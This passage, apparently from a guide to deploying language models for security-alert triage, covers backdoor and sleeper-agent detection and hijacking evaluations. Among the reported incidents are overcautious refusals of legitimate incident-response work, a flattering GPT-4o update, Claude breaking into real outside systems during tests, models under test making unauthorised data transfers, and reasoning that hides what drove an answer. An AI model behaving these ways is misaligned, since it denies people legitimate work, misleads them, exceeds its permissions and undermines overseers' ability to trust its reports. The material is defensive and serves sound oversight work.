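Prompts related to the trigger should get high scores even if they don't set it off. One test model had a backdoor that made it respond to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts with a variant of this score. Their ranking got 0.78, where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random order gets 0.18. For a sleeper agent whose trigger was an exact string, the ranking got 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

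This method gives the operator a list of suspicious topics to review rather than a verdict, so it has no simple false alarm rate. It also needs a trusted model and a set of prompts that includes something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts that they would expect to find in any large collection. The method can still catch backdoors that others miss. In one of their models, they found only weak signs of the memorization that Microsoft's scanner relies on.

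API customers can look for strange answers. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compared the meaning of a model's answers with that of its normal answers, and caught 85% of one sleeper agent's triggered answers with no false alarms. This method is unlikely to help with alert sorting, where a backdoor's answer would be two ordinary words.

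### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All of these detectors might fail against an attacker who knows cryptography well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that approves any application if the applicant changes a few digits of the requested amount in the right way, then sells the secret to applicants. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

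One kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but the proof that it stays hidden assumes the bank can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker builds in a check for a digital signature, like the ones developers use to sign model files. The model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature, which can be made only with the attacker's private key. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, so testing through an API would not reveal the backdoor.

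The other result gives the bank everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For every efficient test *T* that tries to recognize tampered models,

|Pr[*T* flags a tampered model] − Pr[*T* flags an honest model]| ≈ 0

The proof depends on the widely held but unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems, mostly about high-dimensional lattices, are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. It covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't show that a modern language model trained in the usual way could hide such a backdoor. But if the assumption is right, no efficient detector can work on every kind of model.

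An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors planted only through the answers in a model's training examples. If training can teach the model the rule for recognizing triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which an operator would probably have only after an attack. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who changes the weights directly.

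Another reply is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Suppose *n* is 100 and someone wants 20 + 30, which may be one of the corrupted inputs. They pick a random number, say 77, and ask for 20 + 77 and 30 − 77. They get 97 and 53, then ask for 97 + 53 and get 50. Each of the three questions is effectively random, so the result is right more often than not. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

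The 2024 paper proves that similar methods work when the correct answers approximately follow certain simple rules, including linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. An API customer could use these methods because they don't require access to the weights. But nobody knows a rule like that for sorting security alerts, and an alert can't be split into random alerts whose answers add up to the correct answer for the original.

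The operator could still use the idea. If it replaces machine names with neutral codes and removes free text before the model sees an alert, it removes any trigger in those fields without needing to know what the trigger was. This works equally well with a hosted API, and it sends less sensitive information to the vendor. The model may miss some intrusions because it has lost useful details, so the operator would have to repeat its tests on the shortened alerts. A trigger in something the model needs, such as the order or timing of events, would still get through.

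### What evaluators have found in Chinese models

Concern about backdoors often centres on Chinese open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published evaluations of several of them.

The first, from September 2025, covered models from DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. The evaluation tested how easily malicious instructions inserted into a task could hijack an AI agent. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking matters to the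 grid operator because alerts quote text that an intruder may have written.

Newer models have done better. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and comparable overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It also appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models when CAISI tested it in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models' hacking abilities with tasks for specific skills and longer attacks on simulated networks, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains.

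These evaluations measure what a model can do and how easily an outsider can misuse it. A model could score very well on all of them and still contain a backdoor.

The security company CrowdStrike came closer to testing for hidden behaviour in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company's researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from the published weights, so that no filter in DeepSeek's own service could affect the results. They gave it 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. They ran each of the 121 variations of each task five times, which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model scored the code for security, and it agreed with a person on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85.

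DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no such detail, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each variation had 250 answers, so this was 68 vulnerable programs compared with about 48. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly 3% of comparisons, so a few would be expected among 121 variations. The overall pattern is more convincing than this single result, because references to Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code.

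DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. The refusals must come from the weights, since there was no filter around the model.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which could have made its code worse as a side effect. The results fit this explanation fairly well. A saboteur would want a trigger that worked nearly every time and that nobody would use by accident, but these words are common and raised the rate of vulnerable code by only about eight percentage points.

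Such signs can't settle whether a flaw was intentional. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural" trojans when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these trojans just like a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, but careless safety training would have the same effect, so DeepSeek's 94% isn't evidence of a backdoor. An exact, meaningless string that reliably made a model dismiss intrusions would be much stronger evidence of sabotage. The operator would still have to check that the string worked on the developer's original files, because someone else could have planted the backdoor in a later copy.

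The operator can act without first establishing intent. It can take alerts from known intrusions, change only the place names, company names and languages, and see whether the model sorts any of them differently. This test takes an afternoon and works as well through an API as on the operator's own machines. It would be particularly worthwhile for a grid operator in Taiwan.

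## Controlling updates, suspension and withdrawal

Test results can go out of date as soon as the model changes. Self-hosting operators decide when to change the model, but for API customers the provider often decides, and may not notify them.

### What can change behind an API

The vendor of a hosted model can alter every part of the service. A pinned version protects the customer from only some of these changes:

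| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o | Yes, until the retirement date |
| System instructions (text the vendor adds to each request) | Anthropic told its programming tool to keep answers short | No, but a customer that calls the API directly can write its own |
| Filters | Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology questions | No |
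| Routing | Fable 5 hands some security requests to an older model | No |
| Price | Google doubled the input price of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it left preview in June 2025 | No, but a contract can |
| Availability | The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 | No |

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025 had looked like an improvement beforehand, but the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, and the rollback took about a day. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the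 update anyway.

A similar change could hurt the grid operator. If the operator writes in the model's instructions that most alerts are harmless, a version that is more likely to agree might dismiss more of them.

API customers who had asked for a dated version of GPT-4o continued to be served by the old weights. OpenAI also offered the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. A customer that built an alert sorter on that name in effect accepted every future update.

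### How long a pinned version lasts

Vendors retire old versions, partly to free machines for newer ones. By late 2025 the main sellers had published these terms for full releases, with shorter notice for previews:

| Seller | Shortest life of a version | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Usually a year, given as a tentative date | At least 60 days |
| OpenAI's own API | Set model by model | Varies; customers of GPT-4.5 Preview had three months |
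| Google Cloud | Usually a year | Google lists the earliest retirement date for each version |
| Microsoft Azure | 12 months, plus 6 for existing customers | At least 60 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | 12 months | At least 6 months |

The companies revise these terms fairly often, so the operator should write the ones it depends on into its own contract. Sellers can also set different withdrawal dates for the same model, so a customer may be able to keep a version longer by buying it through a cloud company.

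Sixty days is enough time to run a new version on the labelled alerts and check the answers that differ, but not to get the result approved if a safety committee or regulator needs several more months. If approval takes 12 months, a version guaranteed to remain available for one year could be retired on the day the operator starts using it.

Azure customers can also choose whether Microsoft automatically moves them to a newer version when theirs retires. If they refuse, the service stops working at that point. Automatic upgrades are convenient for most offices, but the grid operator should refuse them because it would notice a stopped service much more easily than a missed intrusion.

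### Fable 5 disappears for everyone

Notice periods cover a vendor's own decisions to retire a model, so they didn't help in June 2026, when a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the export-control directive on June 12, three days after the launch. It required Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

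The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that other public models could do the same work, which defenders relied on every day. It also warned that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This account comes from Anthropic, which was subject to the order, and the government may have known more than it told the company.

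The customer is in the same position whoever was right. If the grid operator had moved its alerts to Fable 5 that week, its staff would have had to take over on a Friday evening. At two minutes each, 2,000 alerts a day would take 67 hours, or the full shifts of eight or nine analysts. Hugging Face was trying to use Fable by mid-July, so access had returned by then.

The directive didn't affect Anthropic's other models. An operator that had already tested Claude Opus 4.8 on its alerts could have switched to it the same evening, though the answers would have been somewhat weaker. But a broader order might also cut off a fallback from the same vendor, and operators outside the United States have particular reason to worry about rules based on nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies with staff of different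 nationalities consider whether they need internal controls on AI use based on nationality.

### When hosted models refused to help

An API can also reject a customer's requests while running normally. This happened to Hugging Face after an intrusion into its systems in July 2026, in circumstances similar to the grid operator's. The company was already using language models to sort security data, and they had helped detect the attack. It then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker's AI agents.

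Anthropic's models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Opus and Fable, refused much of this work because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Its business depends on open models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the advice is sound. Refusals like these are most likely during a real attack, when the alerts quote the most malicious text and a backlog is most dangerous. The operator can check for them in advance by sending logs from past incidents or staged attacks to the API. It can also apply early for a less restricted version of the model, though the vendor may decline.

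### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An isolated deployment prevents many sudden changes, because the vendor can't reach the model. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two courts about how much protection isolation provides.

The fullest account of the dispute is the August 27 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The case title uses the administration's new name for the Defense Department. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared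 the company a supply chain risk.

Hegseth also barred anyone who does business with the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have forced an electricity company that supplied a US base to stop using Claude for its own alerts. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this part of the order.

#### Could the vendor interfere?

The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. On March 17 he told the California court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

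Anthropic replied that it couldn't. It told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", Axios reported, and it added in evidence in California that a deployed model is static. The version for national security users has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The Pentagon offered no evidence against this. In a statement a week after his first, Michael no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the threat was "model poisoning".

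#### Could the Pentagon check an update?

Anthropic and the Pentagon then disputed whether a buyer can verify a new version. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. They use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The Pentagon argued that because AI is opaque, a vendor could introduce vulnerabilities that are hard to detect.

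The California court sided with Anthropic. It pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and had produced no evidence that its own tests would miss a planted flaw. The Pentagon also did not claim that its audit of the existing software had found any tampering.

This finding concerned the evidence the two sides had submitted, and it doesn't establish that such tests work. Prompts that imitate ordinary use will almost never contain a secret trigger, so the Pentagon's general worry was reasonable, but it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the judge noted that many defence IT suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The court therefore found no basis for singling out Anthropic, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

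#### The appeal court's different answer

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system, while the law in the appeal covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter.

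The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, so its conclusion didn't depend on a remote switch. Those restrictions had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for people who deceive and sabotage. CCIA quotes her objection that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

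The California ruling describes one case, in 2025, in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The grid operator can deal with refusals more easily than with hidden triggers, because it can test a model for refusals on its own alerts before installing it. A static model that accepted those alerts in testing should keep accepting similar ones.

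At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply stop buying a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The California court agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendors. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings before.

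#### Months of migration

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because any vendor can fall behind.

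One of the world's best-funded buyers took more than six months to change models, even though it had wanted to leave. It had that much time because its installed copies kept working, whereas Fable 5's API customers lost access to their model the same evening.

### Freezing the model and patching the rest

A buyer that self-hosts an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. The developer can't retire the copy or raise its price. A government could order the buyer to stop using it, but nobody can switch it off remotely. The serving software still needs regular maintenance.

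In spring 2025 the developers of vLLM, a program that many self-hosters use to serve models, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. It let an attacker who could reach certain network ports run their own code on the machine, but it affected only installations that used an add-on called Mooncake. Another flaw, disclosed that November, affected servers that accepted prompts as ready-made lists of numbers. A malicious prompt could crash the server and possibly run code on it. An intruder who exploited either flaw on the alert sorter's machine could have read the alerts or changed the answers without altering the weights.

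The operator should therefore patch quickly, but a new version of the serving software may also change the calculations. The operator can install the patch on a spare machine and compare token probabilities on its saved test alerts, as it would after a driver update. It can block the affected ports or turn off the vulnerable feature while analysts check any differences. It may also be able to apply the security fix without the new version's other changes.

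The frozen model never improves. If someone publishes a phrase that makes it dismiss alerts, the developer may fix the problem in its next release, but the operator's copy will keep the weakness. The operator can remove the phrase from incoming alerts or add a fixed rule, although attackers will probably find variations. The vendor of a hosted model can fix such a weakness for all its customers within hours, which is an advantage of accepting changes that the buyer doesn't control. Newer models can also be safer. An operator that froze a Chinese open-weight model in 2025 may have kept one that is easier to hijack than GLM-5.2.

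### How far behind approval leaves a buyer

Suppose a developer releases a new version every two months, roughly the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases between June and November 2026. The operator starts evaluating a version on the day it comes out and approves it 12 months later. By then the developer has released

12 ÷ 2 = 6

newer versions. The operator starts evaluating the newest of these at once, which takes another 12 months. Just before the replacement is ready, the model in use is 11 releases behind.

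| Time to approve | Releases behind on the first day of use | Releases behind just before replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 | 11 |
| 6 months | 3 | 5 |
| 1 month | 0 | 1 |

The operator could stay six releases behind by evaluating every release, but it would have to run six evaluations at once. For a self-hoster, the approval delay adds to the gap between open-weight and closed models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 12-month approval would have widened that gap from about eight months to about 20.

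An operator whose model is 11 releases behind hasn't necessarily chosen badly, because an old model that detects intrusions into the operator's systems is better than a new one that nobody has tested. But attackers can use the newest models immediately. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to respond to the July attack against it only because it was willing to run a model released the month before.

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth set a target for the Pentagon to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. With releases every two months, a Pentagon that took the full 30 days would be one release behind half the time. Thirty days is enough for the grid operator to check 2,995 answers and to have the model sort live alerts for a few weeks without acting on its answers. A serious search for backdoors would be difficult to fit in, although the Pentagon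 itself told the court that a vendor could hide vulnerabilities in a new model.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of other products have found ways to shorten repeat approvals without dropping them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again. The FDA's guidance on devices that use AI, finalized in December 2024, recommends three parts:

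- A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for someone to verify.
- A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

The device must keep its intended use. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

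The grid operator could agree a similar plan with its safety committee. The plan might let the operator move to the next version in the same model family if the new version meets the original miss-rate limit and does no worse on any type of intrusion. A model from another vendor, or a new task such as disconnecting machines, would need full approval. Most updates might then take a month instead of a year.

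Unlike a device maker, which designs its own changes, an API customer often learns only that a new version is "better". The operator's plan can therefore specify the tests but not the modification, which makes its assurance weaker than that of the FDA's plan. It also works only if the vendor keeps the old version running until the tests are finished.

The EU's Common Criteria scheme, which has been in operation since February 2025, offers a related remedy for security patches. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated together with the product. The laboratory checks how the vendor develops and releases patches, and whether the update mechanism works as claimed. What happens afterwards depends on the patch:

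- If it affects only parts outside the evaluated product, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If it makes a minor change that the vendor described in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate.
- If it fixes a critical vulnerability, the vendor can release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

The vendor has five working days to report the patch or send it to the laboratory. This is better for customers than the FIPS 140 rules, under which a patched encryption module initially has no validation.

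A procedure like this would suit the serving software, where engineers can usually identify what a patch affects. It would suit the model much less well, because retraining can change any answer and the model has no separate evaluated part that a developer could leave unchanged.

### Introducing a new version and going back

Even a version that passes every planned test can have a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's did. The operator can limit the damage by introducing the new version gradually.

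The new version would first sort the labelled alerts as a regression test. Then both versions would sort live alerts for a few weeks. Staff would act only on the old version's answers, and analysts would examine the cases where the two versions disagreed. After that, the new version could take over 5% of the alerts, or 100 a day, and then a growing share.

The 5% stage is good for catching crashes, slow answers and sudden changes in how many alerts the model files, but it reveals very little about missed intrusions. If two alerts a day come from real intrusions, only one every ten days would reach the new version. The operator should therefore add alerts from staged attacks, and keep the old version sorting the same alerts in the background for as long as it can afford to run both.

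Before updating, the operator should decide what would make it roll back to the old version, such as the new version missing a single staged attack that the old one caught. It should also practise rolling back. A self-hoster needs the old weights, template and settings to do this, and should store them separately from the serving software so that restoring the old model doesn't also restore a security hole the operator has since patched.

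An API customer can go back to the old version only until the provider retires it. If the customer receives 60 days' notice and spends 40 of them on testing, it has 20 days left to find problems with the new version in real use. It would do better to start testing when the new version comes out than to wait for the retirement notice.

Restoring the old model also does not re-sort the alerts that the faulty one has already filed. OpenAI's update was in use for about four days, and in that time the grid operator's model would file 8,000 alerts. The old version could sort them again within hours if the operator had kept them and knew which version had handled each one.

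## Keeping records and securing the right to audit

Suppose the grid operator discovers an intruder in a substation network on October 14 and traces the break-in to a laptop that connected on September 9. The monitoring software raised an alert that night, but the model classified it as harmless. Investigators can find out why, and whether the model did the same with similar alerts, only if someone kept the right records.

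### What the log has to contain

A useful log entry for that alert would include:

- the exact input, after the serving stack had put the alert into its prompt template;
- the complete output, including any reasoning text;
- the version of the model and of the serving stack;
- the settings, such as the temperature and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices);
- every tool call and its result;
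- the text of any document the system retrieved for the model;
- the name of the person who approved the answer, or who approved the rule that let the model file alerts without review.

The record needs its own copy of the retrieved documents, even if the operator already has them elsewhere, because the originals can change. Suppose the model looked up the laptop in the equipment list, found it registered to a maintenance contractor, and filed the alert for that reason. If someone has since corrected the list and the record has no copy of the earlier version, the investigators will blame the model for the list's error.

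At about 8 kilobytes per alert, a year of entries takes up less than 6 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. An alert sorter used purely for cybersecurity probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the operator should still keep its logs for several years because intruders can stay hidden for longer than six months. It should encrypt the logs, which would be as useful to an attacker as the alerts themselves. It can also include the hash of each day's log in the next day's log and keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere else. An intruder who edited the entry for September 9 would then have to change every hash from that day on, including the copy stored elsewhere, to hide the change.

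How much of this the operator can record depends on the arrangement:

| Part of the record | Hosted API | Open-weight model on a third party's machines | Self-hosted | Isolated deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request sent and answer received | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| Full prompt, with any text the provider added | Vendor | Host | Buyer | Whoever runs the environment |
| Model version | Buyer has only the name the vendor reports | Buyer has only the name the host reports | Buyer, with a hash | A hash, if the contract allows |
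| Stack version, routing and filters | Vendor, apart from notices to the customer | Host | Buyer | Whoever runs the environment |
| Full reasoning text | Usually vendor only | Buyer, if the host passes it on | Buyer | Depends on the contract |
| Tool calls, documents and approvals | Buyer, if its own software handles them | Buyer, if its own software handles them | Buyer | Buyer, if its own software handles them |

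API customers should also save notices of model switches. If an operator's software discards Fable 5's notice of a switch to an older model, the operator may later investigate the wrong model.

Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows why old records matter. In July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.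 Anthropic would probably never have found the January incident if it had deleted its transcripts after 30 days.

The operator should also keep ordinary network logs. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, which revealed that OpenAI models under test were doing something they shouldn't. The institute contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

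### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the investigators send the September 9 alert to the model again and it returns "wake someone up", they still won't know what went wrong, because the original answer may have been an unlucky random choice.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the stack always picks the most likely token, removes most of the randomness but not all of it. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits,

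(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The answer to one customer's request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in September 2025. They asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the modified software took about 60% longer.

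A two-word answer will rarely change for this reason, unless the model gave two answers nearly equal probability. A change is more likely if the model reasons at length first, because one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

A self-hosting operator can prevent the problem by processing live alerts like its saved test alerts, one at a time with deterministic settings. Its ordinary traffic is light enough for this, although a queue would build up during an attack. The operator also has to keep the old serving stack and a machine of the same type. If it does this from the first day, a rerun in October should reproduce the September answer exactly. Switching to deterministic settings after the incident is too late, because the original answer came from a different calculation.

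An API customer can instead send the same alert to the pinned version 100 times. If the model files it 97 times, the customer has found a lasting weakness. If the model files it only three times, the September answer was probably bad luck, or something in the vendor's stack was different that night. Once the vendor retires the version, the customer can't run this test.

### Reasoning text and summaries

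Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A self-hosting operator can save all of it, while vendors of closed models usually return only a summary. One reason is that competitors could use the full text to train their own models.

A summary of the model's reasoning can leave out the sentence an investigator needs. For example, the full reasoning might include "The device name says the security team has approved this laptop", which would strongly suggest that the intruder had put misleading text in the name. A summary such as "Checked the device details and found no sign of an attack" would hide this. OpenAI can return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that a customer who doesn't want OpenAI to store it can send it back with the next request. But the customer can't decrypt it, and so can't use it as a record.

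Independent evaluators ask for the full text when they can get it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided it, along with access to their most capable internal models, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Even the full text of a model's reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are old now, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the problem remains open. As part of a study at OpenAI, Apollo Research is examining whether a model's reasoning would reveal that it was working against its developer.

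The operator should therefore use the reasoning as a source of hypotheses. If the text mentions the contractor, the investigators can remove the contractor's entry from the input and rerun the alert several times. If the model stops filing the alert, they have much better evidence than the text alone provides. This test also works through an API, and even if the customer never saw any reasoning.

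### Zero retention and misuse monitoring

Deleting data quickly protects the operator against leaks but makes incidents harder to investigate. By October 14, a vendor that keeps traffic for 30 days would already have deleted the September 9 alert. Under OpenAI's zero-retention terms, the vendor would never have stored the text. In either case, the operator would have the only copy, which wouldn't show which server handled the request or which filters were active.

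The operator could ask the vendor to keep a technical record of each request without its text. The record would contain a request number, the time, the server group, the stack version and any filter decisions. The operator could match the request number to its own log, and anyone who stole the vendor's record would learn almost nothing about the network. Anthropic's newer scheme, in which customers hold the stored traffic themselves, might serve the same purpose if the stored copy includes these details.

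Vendors can't always delete data on schedule. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them as evidence. The order lasted until that September. It didn't cover API customers with zero-retention terms, which is a good reason to have those terms in the contract.

Vendors also use stored traffic to look for misuse. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for hacking. The group had automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no vendor could have noticed.

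A buyer that self-hosts loses the vendor's monitoring for suspicious requests. The loss is small for an alert sorter, which receives all its requests from one program. It would matter more if the operator also let its 500 engineers chat with the model, because one of them might use it to plan sabotage, or an intruder might steal an engineer's password. The operator would then need its own staff to monitor requests, and they couldn't look for patterns across thousands of customers as a vendor can.

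### What SOC 2, ISO 42001 and FedRAMP examine

When a customer asks a vendor for evidence about its controls, the vendor usually offers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 42001 certificate. These help the customer check how the vendor handles data, but neither shows whether the model gives good answers.

A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm that the vendor hires. The auditors always examine security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and any failures. The operator should ask for Type 2 and read the section on what customers have to do themselves.

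"Processing integrity" concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. An auditor of a hosted model could confirm that every alert received a reply from the intended system, but would have no standard for judging whether "file it" was the right reply.

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. An accredited certification body checks that the organization assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, considers the effects on people and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks in between.

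| Scheme | An auditor might check | The auditor would not check |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | That former employees lose access to customer data | That the model recognizes a stolen laptop |
| ISO 42001 | That someone assessed the risks of a new model before release | That the assessment was right about this operator's alerts |
| FedRAMP | That staff install security patches on time | That a patched service sorts alerts as it did before |

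All three examine an organization's procedures and controls, but a company can follow a good procedure and still release a bad model. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, yet an auditor who checked whether the company had run its planned tests could have found no problems.

### Audit rights for banks

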